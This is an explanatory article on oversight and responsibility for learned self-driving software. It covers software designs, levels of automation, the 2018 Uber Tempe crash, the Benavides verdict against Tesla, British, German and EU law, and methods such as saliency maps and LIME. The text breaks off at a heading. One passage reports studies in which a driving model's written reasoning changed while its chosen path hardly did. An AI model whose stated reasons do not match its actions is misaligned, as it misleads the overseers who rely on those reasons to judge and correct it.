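# Explainability, responsibility and human oversight in self-driving car software

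## How learned driving software works and where people oversee it

Self-driving car software does some or all of a human driver's steering, braking and watching of the road. For more than twenty years engineers wrote most of it as explicit rules, but now much of it is learned. Engineers choose the structure of a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure adjusts those numbers until the output matches recorded examples of good driving. Nobody writes these numbers or can read them as rules, so a car may slow down reliably near schools even though its software contains no line of code about schools.

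This matters because people are responsible for what the car does. A driver may have to correct it, an engineer has to decide whether a new version is fit for the road, and an investigator has to find out what went wrong after a crash. None of them can learn what they need to know by reading the code. The other evidence they can examine depends on how the software is designed.

### Three software designs

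The oldest design is the modular pipeline, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes as a chain of separate components. Perception detects objects in the sensor data and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path for the car, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A person can inspect the data passed between modules, such as an entry recording a pedestrian 14 metres ahead who is walking left. If the car drives at a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether perception missed the person, prediction got the walking direction wrong, or planning left too little room.

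The modules are often learned, so an engineer can trace a fault to the perception module and still not know why it failed. The interfaces between modules also omit information. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares a motorway beside a queue of traffic with a street where a school has just let out. A map of free space looks much the same in both scenes, but the car can reasonably use all of that space only on the motorway. Neither a planner nor a person can distinguish the two scenes from the map alone.

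An end-to-end design replaces the chain with one network that runs from sensor data to a path, or directly to steering and acceleration. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the network usually learns first by imitating competent human drivers, then improves through reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated. This second phase rewards larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, discarding thousands of lines of hand-written code.

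Here a person can inspect the input images, the output path, the training data and the reward. The network computes the path from the images using arrays of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds*, a 2026 paper on driving models, concludes that such networks offer no principled way to examine their internal reasoning. Researchers can sometimes extract structure from a trained network, but Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that retraining on slightly different data can change that structure arbitrarily. An engineer who has understood one version may therefore have to analyze the next from scratch.

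Commercial systems mix the two designs. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a network trained this way may or may not have separate parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a mixed model. Error signals pass through the whole network during training, yet the model still outputs objects and road elements that engineers can compare with the real scene. A separate onboard layer checks every proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer tests paths against physical limits and traffic law and is itself based on AI. NVIDIA similarly pairs an end-to-end model with a conventional safety system in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Both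 accounts come from the companies, and neither gives a figure for how often the check overrules the driving network.

The newest design is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a driving path. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the software converts images from several cameras and the car's own recent motion into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. The language model writes a short piece of reasoning, for instance that the car should edge right because a stopped truck blocks part of the lane. Another component then produces a path of 64 points, ten per second, covering 6.4 seconds of driving. Each step takes the earlier ones as input, so the text can influence the path. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds in the car.

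A person can read that text, whereas an ordinary end-to-end network produces none. But the text may not explain the path the model chooses. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports cases in which a later Alpamayo model's reasoning changed and its path hardly did. The models that run in cars may also not produce such text. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes Alpamayo as primarily a teacher, a large model whose behaviour developers train smaller ones to copy. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker XPeng launched the full rollout of its second-generation VLA on 22 September 2026. Gasgoo's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* says that this generation no longer uses a language model as an intermediate translator, so it may produce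 no readable reasoning.

### Interpretability, explainability and two related terms

A model is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand its inner workings directly. A hand-written rule that caps the car's speed at the last posted limit is interpretable, because anyone who reads the rule knows what the car will do. A network that learned to slow down by training on thousands of hours of video is not.

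Explainability is how well someone can account for a system's outputs to another person, often by applying a separate method afterwards. For example, the method might colour the parts of a camera image that most affected a decision to brake. The network itself remains just as hard to understand, and the coloured image can be wrong about what affected the decision.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If the training photographs show speed-limit signs only in clear weather, fog is a distribution shift even though the signs are the same. A network will normally still return an answer for a foggy image, but the answer may be wrong.

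A system has a human in the loop if, in certain cases, it needs a person's decision before it acts. One example is a driverless car that stops at a blocked junction and waits for someone to confirm a way round. A car whose driver watches the road and may grab the wheel does not, strictly speaking, have a human in the loop, because it keeps going without a decision from the driver. Many writers use the phrase for both arrangements, which obscures how differently the two cars behave when the person fails to act.

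### What the levels of automation require of people

The engineering association SAE International sets out the usual classification of automated driving in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which has six levels, from 0 to 5. ISO, the international standards body, lists an equivalent 2021 text as its published edition. According to ISO's German member, DIN, a successor has been in preparation since August 2023. The levels differ in what the human has to do, and most of the debate about oversight concerns three of them.

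- **Level 2, driver assistance.** The software steers and controls speed, and the driver must supervise at all times. A summary chart from SAE International (2021) puts the duty plainly: the driver must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety. SAE's own name for this level is partial driving automation.
- **Level 3, conditional automation.** The software performs the whole driving task within stated limits, such as slow motorway traffic. The person need not watch the road but must take over when the system issues a request.
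- **Level 4, high automation.** The software drives within its limits and must also deal with its own failures. If it cannot continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a safe stopped state, without relying on anyone inside. The person is a passenger and may sleep.

SAE uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for the combined hardware and software at Levels 3 and 4, but not at Level 2. The system's operational design domain is its stated operating limits, which may cover road types, weather, speed and area.

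A system's automation level reflects what its manufacturer intends it to do. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests can establish the level, and that a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still responsible for taking over. An overseer can therefore use the level to determine who is supposed to be watching, but not who actually is. Although SAE also rules out qualified or fractional levels, carmakers sell what Nebot and Berrio Perez call "L2++" systems. These can drive an entire city trip, but the driver must still supervise, as in any other Level 2 car.

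### Who oversees the software, and how long each person has

Suppose a car approaches a 60 km/h sign in fog and the software reads it as 80. Five kinds of people may have to deal with the mistake. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates, not legal deadlines.

| Overseer | What this person needs to know | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | That the car is about to travel at the wrong speed | A few seconds |
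| Remote assistant, who advises a driverless car from elsewhere | What the cameras show and which decision the car is waiting for | Seconds to minutes, if the car can slow down or stop |
| Safety engineer | Whether other cars misread signs in fog, and whether the training data contained enough fog | Days to weeks |
| Investigator | Which software version ran, what it received and put out, and whether a warning reached anyone | Months |
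| Regulator | Whether the remaining cars are safe enough to stay on the road | Days for an urgent restriction, months or years for a new rule |

The driver has the least time to catch a mistake. At 80 km/h a car covers 22 metres per second, so if fog hides the sign until it is 50 metres away, the driver has a little over two seconds before passing it. An explanation of the neural network would be useless in that time, but seeing a large "80" on the dashboard and 60 on the real sign might help. Ullrich and colleagues note that sign recognition in current cars only informs the driver, who decides how to respond. The mistake becomes more serious once the same output sets the car's speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is almost 80% longer from 80 km/h than from 60.

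A Level 3 system might not warn the person. SAE's definitions require it to issue a request to intervene when it is about to leave its operational design domain or when it detects a relevant failure. The request must leave "sufficient time", but the definition doesn't specify how many seconds that is. If dense fog lies outside the domain and the system detects it, the system should issue the request. If fog is permitted, the system doesn't detect a confident misreading as a failure, so it continues operating normally. Remote assistance has the same problem, because a car that has classified the sign with confidence doesn't call the assistant.

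Some other component would have to detect that the image is unusual. In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues propose a monitor that compares live images with training images and passes unfamiliar ones to the driver or a remote operator. They assume that the driver has enough time to react, and leave the question of how much time is needed to future research.

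Engineers have more time, but their question is harder because they can learn little about the fleet from one misread sign. Waymo describes using software to search driving records for poor behaviour, then retraining the model and testing it in simulation. To fix the foggy sign error, engineers would probably add more training images taken in fog, and they would then have to check that the retrained network had not become worse at something else. Retraining also complicates the investigator's work, because the cars on the road may be running a different network by the time an inquiry begins. The investigator therefore needs the exact version that was driving the car in the fog and its recorded inputs.

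### Why older safety methods do not carry over

Carmakers already had a method for showing that software was safe. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronic systems malfunction. Engineers identify the hazards, grade each from A to D by how rigorously it must be addressed, derive safety requirements, and verify each stage of development against the previous stage's specification. An assessor can then trace a hazard to the code that prevents it.

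Learned software is built without a complete specification. Salay and colleagues illustrate this with pedestrian recognition. Engineers can specify that the car must identify pedestrians and add partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. They cannot completely define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so they use a set of example images instead. That set is always incomplete, and a network that fits it perfectly may still fail on a new image.

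Salay and colleagues also reviewed the software techniques in the standard's 2011 edition. Of the 75 techniques, 34 apply to individual software units, and about 40% of those could not be used for a machine-learning component. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a neural network. Other techniques needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read a program step by step. Some carried over unchanged, such as testing with extreme input values. Later authors, including Aslansefat and colleagues, cite the result as 40% of software safety methods in general, but the 2017 figure covers only the techniques for individual software units.

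The 2017 study advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end driving networks, because the standard assumes stable components that people can assess individually. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), reviewed the standard's software requirements one by one and proposed adaptations and additions, but acknowledged that understanding of how to use machine learning safely was "still in its infancy". Much of the industry has since adopted end-to-end training anyway, but the separate checks at Waymo and NVIDIA resemble another suggestion from 2017, that developers define an envelope of known safe behaviour and keep the learned component within it.

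Three newer documents address parts of the gap. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that occur although nothing has broken, as when a working camera and a correctly running network still produce the wrong speed limit from the foggy sign. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, concerns the AI components themselves, including their loss of performance in situations that the training data did not represent, which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes. UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, calls for the maker of an autonomous vehicle to provide a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. For the foggy sign, the maker would have to argue that its cars cope acceptably with barely visible signs or stay off the road in such weather.

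## Who is responsible when learned software is driving

After an ordinary crash, police and courts ask what the driver saw and what else the driver could have done. These questions are harder to answer if learned software was driving. The engineers did not choose the car's path, and the person in the driver's seat may not have touched the controls for several minutes. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible for the harm, but courts and legislatures have still had to assign responsibility.

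### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With ordinary machines, somebody usually has this control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
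3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Therefore, for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars that stores images of the ground it has crossed, learns which terrain is easy, and later drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no such command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Society already deals with accidents that are nobody's fault by spreading the cost through insurance or taxes, but Matthias worries that such cases will become common enough to threaten the basis of liability law.

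The third premise fits cars less well than it fits the Mars vehicle. A driving network normally changes when the manufacturer retrains it, and the manufacturer can test how the new version behaves before releasing it. But Matthias also makes a point about neural networks that does apply to cars. People can only infer from a network's behaviour what it has learned, and they cannot look inside to see what it has failed to learn. A manufacturer may know that its network reads nearly all speed-limit signs correctly without knowing that it will misread a certain sign in fog.

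Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers. This concession has broad implications, because a dispute about a crash can concern people's earlier decisions instead of the network's individual decision. People decided whether to put the car on the road, how to describe it, and whom to rely on to catch its mistakes, and they could have decided differently.

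In another footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert check every output. He rejects this for a cancer-diagnosis system designed for places without a pathologist, since the system would be pointless if an expert were always available. A driverless taxi would be pointless for the same reason if it always needed a driver. The objection doesn't apply to a Level 2 car, which always has a driver, but that driver has to be attentive for the checking to work.

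### Answerability without fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that there is no gap, because many people are responsible. He starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Most people would be appalled if the driver dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. According to Kiener, the driver owes the family an answer. He should acknowledge his part, explain what happened from his side and assure them that he took care.

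Under what Kiener calls strict moral answerability, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. Neither condition requires fault or foresight, so Matthias's first premise does not apply. Kiener imagines a fatal crash of an autonomous vehicle. Engineers wrote the software that handles sensor data in rare conditions, a quality team simulated unusual situations, compliance officers checked the standards, designers decided which alerts the user would get, and the user relied on the system. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people.

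Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not count answerability without fault as genuine responsibility. On the usual account, a person answers for things that reflect their judgment, and the unlucky lorry driver's judgment was fine. Kiener offers his view as the best explanation of what we expect of the driver, and says that his argument is not conclusive. A court also could not use the view to decide whom to punish, since an answerable person can escape blame by showing that they were careful.

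Kiener adds that being answerable does not require a detailed explanation of what happened. The lorry driver may only need to say that he did his best and failed. But Kiener allows such a short answer when everyone already knows he was careful. After a crash involving learned software, people usually want to find out whether the engineers were careful. An engineer who says "we tested it properly" needs records of the tests and of the software version in the car, even if nobody can explain the network's decision.

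Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate four problems that the phrase "responsibility gap" combines. The first is a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame. The next two are gaps in accountability, where people cannot explain their conduct to those affected or to the public. The fourth is a gap in active responsibility, where engineers and users may not know or care enough about their duties beforehand. A clear explanation of a network's output might help with accountability, but it would not make a driver culpable for failing to react in half a second.

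Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a legal version of the problem. Regulation holds an organization responsible on the assumption that it can foresee and control risks. With AI, a developer may know a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the user knows the purpose but not the weaknesses. Holding one party responsible for everything would make it liable for risks it doesn't know about. They propose keeping the user as the main responsible party and giving the others duties based on what each knows and can prevent.

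### Meaningful human control and the moral crumple zone

Other philosophers ask how to design a system so that the gap does not arise. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the account's two conditions, tracking and tracing.

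A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. For example, a car tracks the presence of a pedestrian if it brakes when someone is in the road and would have driven on if the road had been empty. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

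Neither condition requires a person to hold the wheel. A driver who holds it but misunderstands the system may fail the tracing condition, while an engineer far away may meet it. The account is incomplete because it does not settle whose reasons count. In an example that Baum and colleagues take from Mecacci, a car can respond correctly to every pedestrian and merging vehicle and still fail to act on its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Tracking is also hard to verify in a learned system. Nobody can inspect the network and read off the reasons for its driving, so an engineer has to change the scene many times in simulation and see whether the driving changes with it.

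In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Unlike in Matthias's account, people do find someone to blame in these cases, but they blame that person for too much.

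### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if needed. The NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct how the software had interpreted Herzberg.

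| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (static) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere or along the neighbouring lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
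| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It also treated unknown objects as static. As she walked steadily across the road, the software therefore kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

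The software did not brake when it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, during which the software would check the hazard or the operator could take over, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no signal that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so within its limit of 7 metres per second squared would avoid the collision completely. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph (70 km/h) and would have needed about 27 metres to stop at that limit, but it had roughly 22. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

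Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and it named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had recordings of its operators but rarely checked them, and it had removed the second employee who used to ride in each car.

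The criminal case concerned Vasquez alone. Polk (2019), the attorney of a neighbouring county, had taken over the charging decision because of a conflict of interest. In a letter to the local prosecutor in March 2019, Polk found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons in it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecution said she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road, and that she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers replied that she had been looking at a work messaging program, and that Uber had made an eventual crash inevitable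 by leaving her alone in the car.

The Tempe crash fits Matthias's argument poorly, though it is sometimes treated as an example of the responsibility gap. The delay, the discarded history and the missing rule for people outside crosswalks were design choices, and the NTSB faulted Uber for not managing the *anticipated* risk of its software's limitations. As for the tracing condition, Uber's staff understood those limitations better than Vasquez did, but the company depended on her to act. Elish's idea fits better, because Vasquez had the least influence over the design and received the only criminal conviction. She still bears some blame, since she probably could have prevented the death by watching the road.

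Investigators could identify these faults because Uber's software had separate modules that recorded classifications and path predictions. A single end-to-end network might have left them with only the camera images and the path it produced.

### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

The Benavides case concerned a Level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to supervise it. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. As Carrier Management (2026) describes, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary for law students, states that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two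 pedestrians.

Before the trial, the judge dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. Fortune (2025) reported that she let other claims go to the jury and allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, which go beyond compensating victims to punish the defendant. In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* lists about $129 million in compensatory damages, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had earlier refused a $60 million settlement offer.

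The plaintiffs did not have to show why the neural network behaved as it did. They argued that the car lacked a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera that checked whether the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. A jury can assess these claims without understanding the network. It can also consider whether the company should have expected drivers to look away, a tendency that researchers have studied at length.

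The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sets out the argument for Tesla in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The Chamber points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator and steering, which overrode the driver-assistance features. It adds that the plaintiffs identified no car from 2019 that would have prevented the crash, and that Florida law judges a product by the technology available when the company made it. Braking for hazards outside the lane could also make a car stop for objects that pose no threat, which might cause a rear-end collision. The Chamber fears that companies will leave out safety features if offering one makes them liable for not offering more.

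The point about the accelerator seems the strongest of these because it weakens the link between the software and the crash, but it does not fully resolve the complaint about driver monitoring. If a car lets its driver use Autopilot while searching the floor for a phone, the company is relying on someone who isn't watching the road to supervise the software, much as Uber did.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the judgment or, failing that, to cap the punitive damages at about $130 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing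 Tesla makes no sense when the jury considered the driver primarily responsible.

The case also shows how heavily responsibility can depend on records. According to Electrek, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations.

### Experiments on blame

Jurors are ordinary people, so it matters how ordinary people divide blame between humans and machines. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary driver controlled the car and a secondary driver could intervene. The researchers varied whether each driver was a human or a machine, and which drivers made a mistake.

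When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on the one that made it. When both did, they blamed the machine less. The researchers concluded that juries might respond too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that national safety rules might work better than leaving standards to the courts.

The Benavides jury also put most of the fault on the human, but it awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the manufacturer. Jurors hear weeks of evidence about a company's decisions, whereas participants in an experiment read a short description. The study is therefore better evidence of how people first react to news of a crash than of how juries decide.

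In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible overseers feel. They recruited 280 people online and kept 274 after checking the data. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone that ran into problems such as bad weather. After each video, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of these actions available. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated responsibility on a seven-point scale.

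People with only one action felt less responsible than those in the other groups (H = 98.87, p < .001 for the overall difference). They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. The groups with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly. So the AI could remove most of the options without reducing the sense of responsibility, as long as people still had a choice. However, accuracy improved only in the group with one action, where people had no choice.

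The paper's abstract states that participants' ratings of the AI did not change between groups, but its results report a significant difference (H = 11.35, p < .01), specifically between the groups with one and six actions. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly. The participants were novices who faced no real consequences, and flying a drone from a menu is very different from grabbing a steering wheel. The closest counterpart in driving is a remote worker who approves a manoeuvre that a stopped car proposes.

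### How British and German law assign responsibility

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle responsibility before a crash happens. A vehicle can be authorized as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it to intervene immediately. Reed and colleagues describe part of the scheme as effectively a driving test for vehicles. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

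Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which takes general responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a user-in-charge, who is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives while the software is driving. If the car misreads a speed-limit sign in fog and goes too fast, the user-in-charge has not committed a speeding offence. The authorities can instead act against the entity, for example by fining it or suspending the authorisation.

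The immunity ends if the system asks the user to take over and the allotted time runs out. Users also keep non-driving duties, such as insuring the vehicle. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle. It also makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold it, and this can apply even if nobody can explain the network's decision. The government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

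The Act would not have protected McGee. Autopilot required constant supervision, so a car with that system could not pass the self-driving test and its driver would remain responsible. Drivers could still be confused about which kind of car they have, so the Act restricts how companies may market vehicles that lack authorization.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The law requires a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres but does not have to watch continuously. When the vehicle cannot continue within its rules, it must enter a minimal risk condition by itself, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor is a human in the loop in the strict sense, because the vehicle waits for their decision.

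In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must ensure that somebody performs this supervision. The keeper is also liable for injuries without proof of fault, up to a statutory limit, and must have insurance that covers the supervisor. Victims can therefore get compensation even if Matthias is right that nobody is morally responsible. Britain reaches a similar result through an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays the victim first and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

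British and German law differ mainly in the role they give a human. British law puts most of the responsibility for driving on a company and relieves the person in the seat of it while the software drives. German law adds a specific role for a supervisor, who has decisions to make. The findings of Faas and colleagues suggest that a supervisor offered only one manoeuvre may feel less responsible for approving it. The role would be more meaningful if the supervisor had several workable options and enough time to compare them.

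### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best-known legal rule on human oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine's output. Faas and colleagues argue that oversight that offers only a pretended choice should not satisfy the Act.

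The AI Act exempts high-risk systems in vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval regulations from nearly all of its requirements (Article 2(2) and Annex I, Section B). Under type approval, an authority checks a vehicle model against technical rules before the manufacturer may sell it, and the legislators wanted to avoid two overlapping approval systems. The Act instead amends the type-approval regulations so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes future technical rules for AI safety components.

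To learn its oversight duties, a carmaker therefore has to look beyond Article 14 to the type-approval rules and the traffic law of each country where its cars will drive. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. A later start date would not by itself bring type-approved vehicles under Article 14.

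## Explanations computed from the network

Suppose a car approaches a zebra crossing at 40 km/h. A pedestrian is stepping off the right-hand kerb, a van is parked on the left, and a traffic light beyond the crossing is red. The car brakes, which looks like good driving, but the network may have responded only to the light. In that case, the car could fail to brake for the next person who crosses while the light is green.

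An engineer can't see why the car braked by reading the network's numbers, but can compute an explanation from them. Some methods examine the network's internal values for a single image. Others change the image and check whether the car still brakes.

### Gradient heat maps

A gradient heat map starts from an image x and one number S that the network computes from it, such as its score for "stop". An algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which is how much S would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The software then colours each pixel by the size of its gradient and lays the colours over the image. The engineer hopes to see a bright patch on the pedestrian at the crossing.

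Gradients describe only tiny changes. If the network's score for "stop" is already as high as it can go, dimming the pedestrian slightly may not affect it, and the pedestrian stays dark on the map. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, fades the image in from a baseline b, usually a black image, and adds up the gradients along the way. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula:

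(x − b) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x dα

Grad-CAM produces a coarser map, in which the engineer sees a soft blob over a region. It takes the small grids of values in the network's last convolutional layer, weights each by its average gradient, adds them up and drops the negative results. Guided backpropagation produces finer detail by discarding negative gradients at each step back through the network.

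### Attention maps

Many networks compute attention weights as part of their normal operation. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes a steering network that divides each camera image into 200 cells and gives each cell a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The network multiplies each cell's features by its weight before it computes the steering. To show the weights as a map, the software only has to enlarge the grid and colour it.

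The planner in *PlanT* (2022) receives a list of objects instead of pixels, so its attention weights rank objects. At the crossing, the pedestrian might rank first and the van second. This ranking does not necessarily show how important each object was to the decision to brake.

### Changing the input

Perturbation methods hide part of the input, run the network again and compare the results. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, uses this to build a local surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the network only for variations of one image. For the crossing it would work as follows:

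1. The software divides the image into n patches, some of which cover the pedestrian, the van or the light.
2. It makes many copies of the image and greys out random patches in each. A list z of ones and zeros records which patches remain visible.
3. It runs the network on every copy and records the output f(z), here the planned braking.
4. It fits a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ by choosing the weights that minimize

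Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the copies. The factor π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalizes a surrogate that uses too many patches. The person sees the patches with the largest weights. If the pedestrian's patch has a weight of 2 m/s², then showing the pedestrian adds roughly that much braking in images close to this one. A linear model can't represent that either the pedestrian or the red light would be enough on its own, so it may split the weight between them.

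SHAP, a related method, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It averages how much each feature adds to the output over many combinations of the other features, and returns a ranked list of the features.

*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) adapts perturbation to planners that take images from six cameras and output a path. It scores a set of image patches with two tests. The path should hardly move when the planner receives only those patches, and it should move a lot when only those patches are removed. Requiring both helps to exclude background patches, which can pass the first test without influencing the path.

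A counterfactual input is one that has been changed so that the network's decision flips. *SAFE* (2023) uses a heat map to choose what to edit. In one example it fades out the vehicle ahead, and the decision changes from "Stop" to "Go". The person sees the original and edited images side by side, which is probably the easiest of these explanations to understand. However, editing can leave smudges unlike anything in the training data, and the network may be reacting to those.

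For the crossing, the engineer would want four versions of the scene, with and without the pedestrian at both a red and a green light. Removing only the pedestrian isn't enough, because the car may still brake for the light even if it would also have braked for the pedestrian alone.

### Intermediate outputs
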